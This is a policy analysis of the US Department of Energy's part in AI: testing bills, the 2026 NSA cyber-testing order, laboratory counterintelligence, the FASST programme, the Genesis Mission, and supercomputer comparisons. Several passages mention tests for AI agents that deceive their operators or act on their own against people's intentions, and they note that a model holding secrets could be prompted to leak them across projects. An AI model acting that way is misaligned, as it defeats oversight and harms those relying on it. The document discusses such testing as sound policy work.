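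The most serious worry is about developers handing their models' weights to DOE. A spy who copied a model's weights would have the model, and DOE would be collecting them from all the leading developers. The laboratories have long experience guarding secrets, but Puglisi told the senators that they are also a major target for foreign intelligence. The bill contains no security rules for the material developers hand over and doesn't bar DOE from using it to improve its own models. DOE could avoid much of the danger by testing models on the companies' computers, since the bill lets it ask for weights but doesn't require it to.

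Blumenthal argued that companies had "rushed to market" with unsafe products. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill and made a good case for mandatory testing. A political quarrel could too easily end a voluntary arrangement like NNSA's with Anthropic.

The bill would create a programme at DOE, but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee rather than the energy committee, where DOE had made its case. The Commerce Committee oversees NIST, and Cantwell was its senior Democrat.

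### The position in late 2026

The next big assignment went to the NSA rather than to either of these agencies. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a secret government process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before the developers release them to "trusted partners", such as firms running critical infrastructure.

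BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that the signed order added the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials consulted. The order also cut the access period from the 90 days in a rejected May draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14 days. But consultation is a much weaker position than the one CAISI had in the AI Action Plan, at least for cyber testing. The order's process for rating models concerns their cyber abilities, so it doesn't settle who should test them for help with nuclear or biological weapons.

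The executive order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval for models, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by September.

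The Federation mainly objects that the NSA both writes and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using independent research centres that work under contract to the government and don't take developers' money, and having NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres it gives as examples all have close ties to the defence and intelligence agencies. Most of DOE's laboratories have the same legal form, but none is among the examples.

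By then, senators were discussing binding rules. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that negotiators might let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Roll Call reported the next month that Thune was working on an AI bill and that Cantwell was not involved in the negotiations.

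Cantwell's own plan is the clearest about who does what, though it isn't yet a bill. NIST would write the standards. Government and outside experts would test models continually, and developers couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be better at detecting whether AI agents deceive their operators. This division seems about right because it limits DOE to the tests that need its classified knowledge.

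*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would involve DOE more. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI, with stricter safeguards at each higher level, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants, with full access to models still in development.

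The proposal takes its hazard levels partly from DOE, which sorts nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread: beyond the site, across it, or only close to the building. The comparison is useful, but engineers can estimate a nuclear facility's hazard largely from the amount and type of radioactive material inside, and AI models have no similar quantity. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide at best, and the model's abilities can change when someone gives it new tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Examiners would therefore have to reassess models repeatedly, including after release.

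The proposal also doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement among NIST, the laboratories and the other agencies over a model's level, or whether an examiner could stop a release.

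## The FASST programme, the security of the laboratories and the Genesis Mission

FASST was a plan for the DOE laboratories to build their own AI for science, energy and nuclear weapons work. Most of what DOE wanted in 2023 had little to do with testing models built by others.

### Why DOE wanted its own AI

The plan grew out of the seven "town hall" meetings that Stevens helped run over four years, with people from all 17 laboratories, more than 30 universities and dozens of companies. The laboratories set out the results in a 200-page report, *AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, which DOE released in May 2023. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, described the six uses of AI it proposed:

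- foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models, trained for science
- "surrogate" models, which learn from the output of a slow simulation and then imitate it much faster
- predicting a material's properties, or finding a material that has the properties someone wants
- designing and controlling complex machines such as particle accelerators
- robotic laboratories that carry out experiments largely by themselves
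- writing and improving software

The report also described how AI designs could be a starting point for new nuclear weapons. It said scientific foundation models would take a "moonshot" effort, and acknowledged that researchers often can't tell how an AI model reached its answer, which makes the answer hard to check.

Turk presented FASST to the senators as the proposal that came out of this work. Stevens, who compared the effort with the Manhattan Project, had been slightly more specific about its scale a few weeks earlier. According to Taylor, he told a DOE advisory committee that it could be "several times or more" the scale of the Exascale Computing Project. He also said that DOE was probably the wrong agency to lead on monitoring and regulating AI. Congress had just capped federal spending, and both chambers were proposing to cut the budget of DOE's computing research office by 5%,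 so Stevens was hoping for a special appropriation outside the normal budget.

In his written testimony, Stevens supported using commercial models such as GPT-4 wherever they were the best tool, but he gave three reasons for going beyond them. Companies would never train their models deeply on DOE's scientific data, which he said was thousands of times larger than the data the largest models had learned from. Scientists and people running critical systems needed models with known training data and answers they could check. Some of the work also had to happen on secure sites.

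The argument about data is the best of these, although DOE would have to clean and organise much of the data before a model could learn from it. Reliability is a fair concern, but knowing what went into a model doesn't make its answers right. The security argument has weakened the most, because a company's model can run on a secure site, as Claude did for NNSA's tests. But the government's later quarrel with Anthropic supports Stevens for a reason he didn't mention, which is that a laboratory that depends on a commercial model can lose it because of a dispute unrelated to the laboratory's work.

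### The $26 billion comparison

Manchin's comparison of $26 billion a year for China with $3.3 billion for the US government made the need look urgent. The figures come from different years and measure different things. The Chinese figure appears to come from a market forecast, IDC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022), which covers AI spending by everyone in China, including banks and telecoms companies. More than half of that spending is for hardware. The American figure covers only federal AI contracts in fiscal 2022, according to FedScoop's *Federal gov spending on AI hit $3.3B in fiscal 2022*. Stevens added to the confusion by describing the $26 billion as public investment.

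IDC's forecast allows a fairer comparison. It put AI spending in 2026 at $2.51 billion for Chinese local governments and $1.37 billion for the central government, or $3.88 billion altogether. Working backwards from IDC's growth rates gives about $1.7 billion for 2022, roughly half of what the US government spent on contracts that year. The United States was also ahead when private spending is included. Data Center Knowledge's *China set to more than double AI spending by 2026* pointed out that, on the same forecast, China would rank second to the United States in 2026.

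The figures don't show Beijing outspending Washington eight to one, though the comparison is still rough because the two sources define AI spending differently and neither covers all government support for the industry.

Manchin had stopped using China's spending figures by his next hearing on the subject, in September 2024. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), he said the government didn't trust them and showed a chart of research papers instead. China had produced 37% of the high-quality papers on AI and the United States 13%. Manchin told the committee this meant China had "37 percent more capabilities", but a share of papers doesn't measure capabilities.

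### The dispute over theft

Barrasso was more worried about who worked at the laboratories. He asked Turk whether the benefits of employing Chinese nationals outweighed the risks, and said 162 of them "actually stole sensitive research material" from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

The number matches one in *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), in which Strider Technologies counted 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Strider did not accuse them of stealing, and wrote that its report "does not suggest any illegal activities". Of the 162, 98 were postdoctoral researchers and 49 were visiting scholars, and neither group had access to the most sensitive work. Only 15 had been permanent staff. Barrasso had been more careful in his opening remarks, when he said that China had "targeted" the researchers.

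Strider's findings are still worrying. Thirteen of the 15 permanent staff joined Chinese government talent programmes, which offer scientists money and posts in return for serving China's research goals. At least one of the 15 had held a clearance for top secret nuclear information. Zhao Yusheng, a permanent staff member, received American funding for research on warheads that penetrate deep underground, and a postdoctoral researcher he sponsored later filed a Chinese defence patent on similar technology. But Strider counted only people who returned to China, so its figures can't show how many Chinese scientists stayed or what Los Alamos gained from them.

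Puglisi's testimony helps explain how China can benefit without stealing anything. Her written testimony, published by CSET, cited China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires all citizens and organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A visiting Chinese scientist may therefore have to hand over data even if the laboratory's rules forbid it. She also listed legal routes, such as conferences, investments and university places, and warned that a policy aimed only at illegal acts, intelligence officers and military technology would fail. Scientists who return home also take their know-how with them. At the hearing, Puglisi told John Hoeven of North Dakota that American safeguards mostly protect tangible things, while China also wants the know-how to use them.

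She wanted researchers and institutions to disclose foreign money and talent contracts, and China to have access to American facilities only if it shared its own data. She also wanted new research programmes, which would have included FASST, to build in security from the start. But she warned that "closing our doors" would help China by depriving the United States of foreign-born scientists and discrediting more sensible measures.

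Turk described three safeguards, according to Rev's transcript. DOE's laboratories don't employ people who take part in foreign talent programmes. DOE uses a "risk matrix" to identify sensitive technologies that need extra protection even when the research isn't secret, and AI is one of the matrix's six areas. DOE also has counterintelligence staff who cover every laboratory.

These are sensible measures, but Turk didn't really answer Barrasso's question. He said more than 90% of top foreign AI doctoral students were still in the United States five years after graduating. That figure covers students from every country at universities across the United States, so it doesn't show how many Chinese scientists leave the laboratories or what they take with them.

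Hirono, by contrast, criticised the China Initiative, the Justice Department's 2018–2022 campaign against Chinese economic espionage, for going after researchers "on shoddy evidence". She said it had encouraged abuse of Asian Americans and would send talented people elsewhere. Barrasso's use of "stole" is a small example of what she objected to, since it described 162 people's career moves as crimes.

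Better public evidence might have helped. Barrasso said in 2024 that Congress had ordered a study of counterintelligence at the laboratories, and that the contractor, MITRE, had delivered an unclassified report in April 2023. The energy secretary then classified it, and DOE refused Barrasso's request to release it. DOE may have had good reasons, since a list of weaknesses would be useful to spies, but it could probably have published a summary.

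Some restrictions have since become law. In December 2024 Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the government grants a waiver. The intelligence authorisation act for 2025 also strengthened DOE's research security, as New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich noted at the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' February 2025 hearing, *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk*. These measures added to rules in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which DOE was already putting into effect when Turk testified.

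Paul Dabbar, who oversaw DOE's science programmes during Trump's first term, asked senators at the 2025 hearing to consider extending the ban to all 17 laboratories. He said the existing rules left officials and laboratory staff too much discretion. But most of the other laboratories do a lot of research that they intend to publish, so a general ban would do more harm there, with less to protect. Using the risk matrix to restrict particular projects, with fewer exceptions, seems better.

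An AI model trained on secrets would create a different security problem. In his statement on the 2023 hearing, Kaushik supported building such models but warned that they could give adversaries "a single point of attack". Agencies normally limit the damage a spy can do by giving each person only the secrets they need. A model trained on secrets from many projects would hold them all in one place, and someone allowed to use it for one project might get it to reveal those of another. Anyone who copied its weights could question it indefinitely without being noticed.

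DOE could reduce the danger by training separate models for separate projects. It could also keep the secret documents outside the model and let the model look up only those the user is allowed to see. Both approaches would lose some of the benefit of combining everything, but that seems worthwhile to protect nuclear weapons data.

### FASST and the Department of Energy AI Act

DOE formally launched FASST in May 2024. Turk asked his audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. The president's budget requested $455 million. Kaushik told Axios that the programme would arguably need tens of billions over five years, and a former congressional staffer said the laboratories had discussed funding at that level.

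Helena Fu, who directed DOE's new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, was one of the programme's main advocates. Her office coordinated the department's work on AI, biotechnology, microelectronics and quantum science. Fu said FASST would concentrate on problems that companies wouldn't or couldn't invest in. Axios cited a DOE project with Microsoft as an early example of AI speeding up discovery. The project had designed a battery material needing 70% less lithium.

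In July the department published a roadmap for FASST, which it introduced in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). FASST had four parts: preparing scientific data for AI, building more energy-efficient AI supercomputers, developing safe and trustworthy models, and applying them to science, energy and national security.

Manchin and Murkowski's bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, used nearly the same four parts and would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, more than five times the president's request. Congress would still have had to provide the money through a separate law. At least eight laboratories would have hosted AI research centres, each with at least $30 million a year, and DOE would have hired at least 500 researchers. The bill would also have given Fu's office a permanent basis in law. Other sections followed up on questions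 from the 2023 hearing. They would have created a programme to speed up permits, which Murkowski had asked about, and set new rules on using AI to connect power plants to the grid, which King had raised.

Besides research, the bill provided for a DOE programme to "evaluate and mitigate" AI risks, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies. DOE would have had to consider whether AI could produce classified information, help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, write malicious software, deceive its operators, or act on its own against people's intentions. The bill also called for research on alignment. But it gave DOE no power to make a company hand over a model, so the programme would have depended on companies volunteering their models, unlike the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's later bill.

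At the September 2024 hearing, Manchin submitted a letter of support from HPE and the chipmakers AMD, Arm, Intel and Micron, all of which could expect to sell equipment to the programme. He also asked the witnesses whether Congress was paying the National Science Foundation to duplicate DOE's work. Fu replied that the two agencies complemented each other. She said that the foundation mainly supported university researchers and training, while DOE organised large teams around particular problems.

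The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Manchin left the Senate at the same time. The next month, Heinrich said that the Trump administration had laid off 1,800 DOE employees, including experts in critical and emerging technologies, and was trying to get some of them back. He called the layoffs themselves a counterintelligence risk, because people with top security clearances had left before their clearances were properly ended.

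### The Genesis Mission

FASST ended with the change of administration, but most of its ideas carried over into the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, as Stevens had done with his own proposal. It told DOE to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories in one system, where researchers could train scientific models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. The administration hoped to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

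The data, computing and scientific applications therefore carried over from FASST almost unchanged, while most of the safety work did not. The order has rules for protecting the system and vetting its outside users, but nothing like the AI risk programme in Manchin's bill. CAISI and NNSA continued to test companies' models separately.

There's a good case for that separation, since DOE would otherwise have been judging the companies it was working with. But it left alignment research without a clear place in DOE's main AI programme. Stevens had told the senators that nobody knew how to solve alignment, and the problem clearly matters for a programme that lets AI agents run experiments.

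The order provided no money. In December 2025 DOE announced more than $320 million for the shared computing and data system, scientific models and robotic laboratories. In February 2026 it published 26 challenges for the mission, on subjects including nuclear power, the electricity grid and critical minerals, and the next month it offered $293 million to teams working on them. The two sums total a little over $600 million, about a quarter of what Manchin's bill would have authorised for a single year. This excludes the supercomputers and any contributions from companies.

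Companies have a much bigger part in Genesis than Stevens's testimony suggested. In December 2025, twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed agreements to work with DOE. The laboratories still develop their own scientific models, but the mission also relies on the commercial models that Stevens thought DOE had to go beyond.

### Whether DOE's computers were unmatched

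Part of the reason is computing power. In 2023 the witnesses presented DOE's machines as a unique advantage, but Taylor reported that a committee advising DOE's computing research office thought China had "at least matched" American supercomputing.

The claim was more accurate as a comparison with American companies at the time. Frontier has about 38,000 graphics processors, and press reports put the number OpenAI used to train GPT-4 at around 25,000, of roughly similar speed. Frontier was also capable of serious AI work. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators in 2024 that his laboratory, AMD and Microsoft had developed software that could train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier.

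Companies overtook DOE within a year of the hearing. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 newer Nvidia processors, and soon doubled it. The manufacturers' figures for the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training allow a rough comparison:

| Machine | Processors (approx.) | Peak AI speed (billion billion calculations a second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
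| Frontier (DOE, 2022) | 38,000 | 14 |
| El Capitan (DOE, 2024) | 44,500 | 44 |
| Colossus (xAI, 2024) | 100,000 | 99 |
| Colossus after doubling (xAI, 2025) | 200,000 | 198 |

Real speeds are lower, but the gap is too large for that to change the result. DOE also divides its machines among many research projects, while a company can use most of a data centre to train one model. DOE's older machines are still better for simulations that need very precise arithmetic, including those of nuclear weapons. The TOP500 ranking measures that kind of arithmetic, so Frontier's first place didn't show that DOE would stay ahead in AI.

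DOE's planned machines would narrow the gap but not close it. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a computer for Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. It would have roughly as much AI computing power as Colossus had in early 2025. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already planned to have about four times as many processors of the same generation. DOE is building Solstice with Nvidia and the cloud computing company Oracle, under an arrangement where industry invests in the machine and shares its use.
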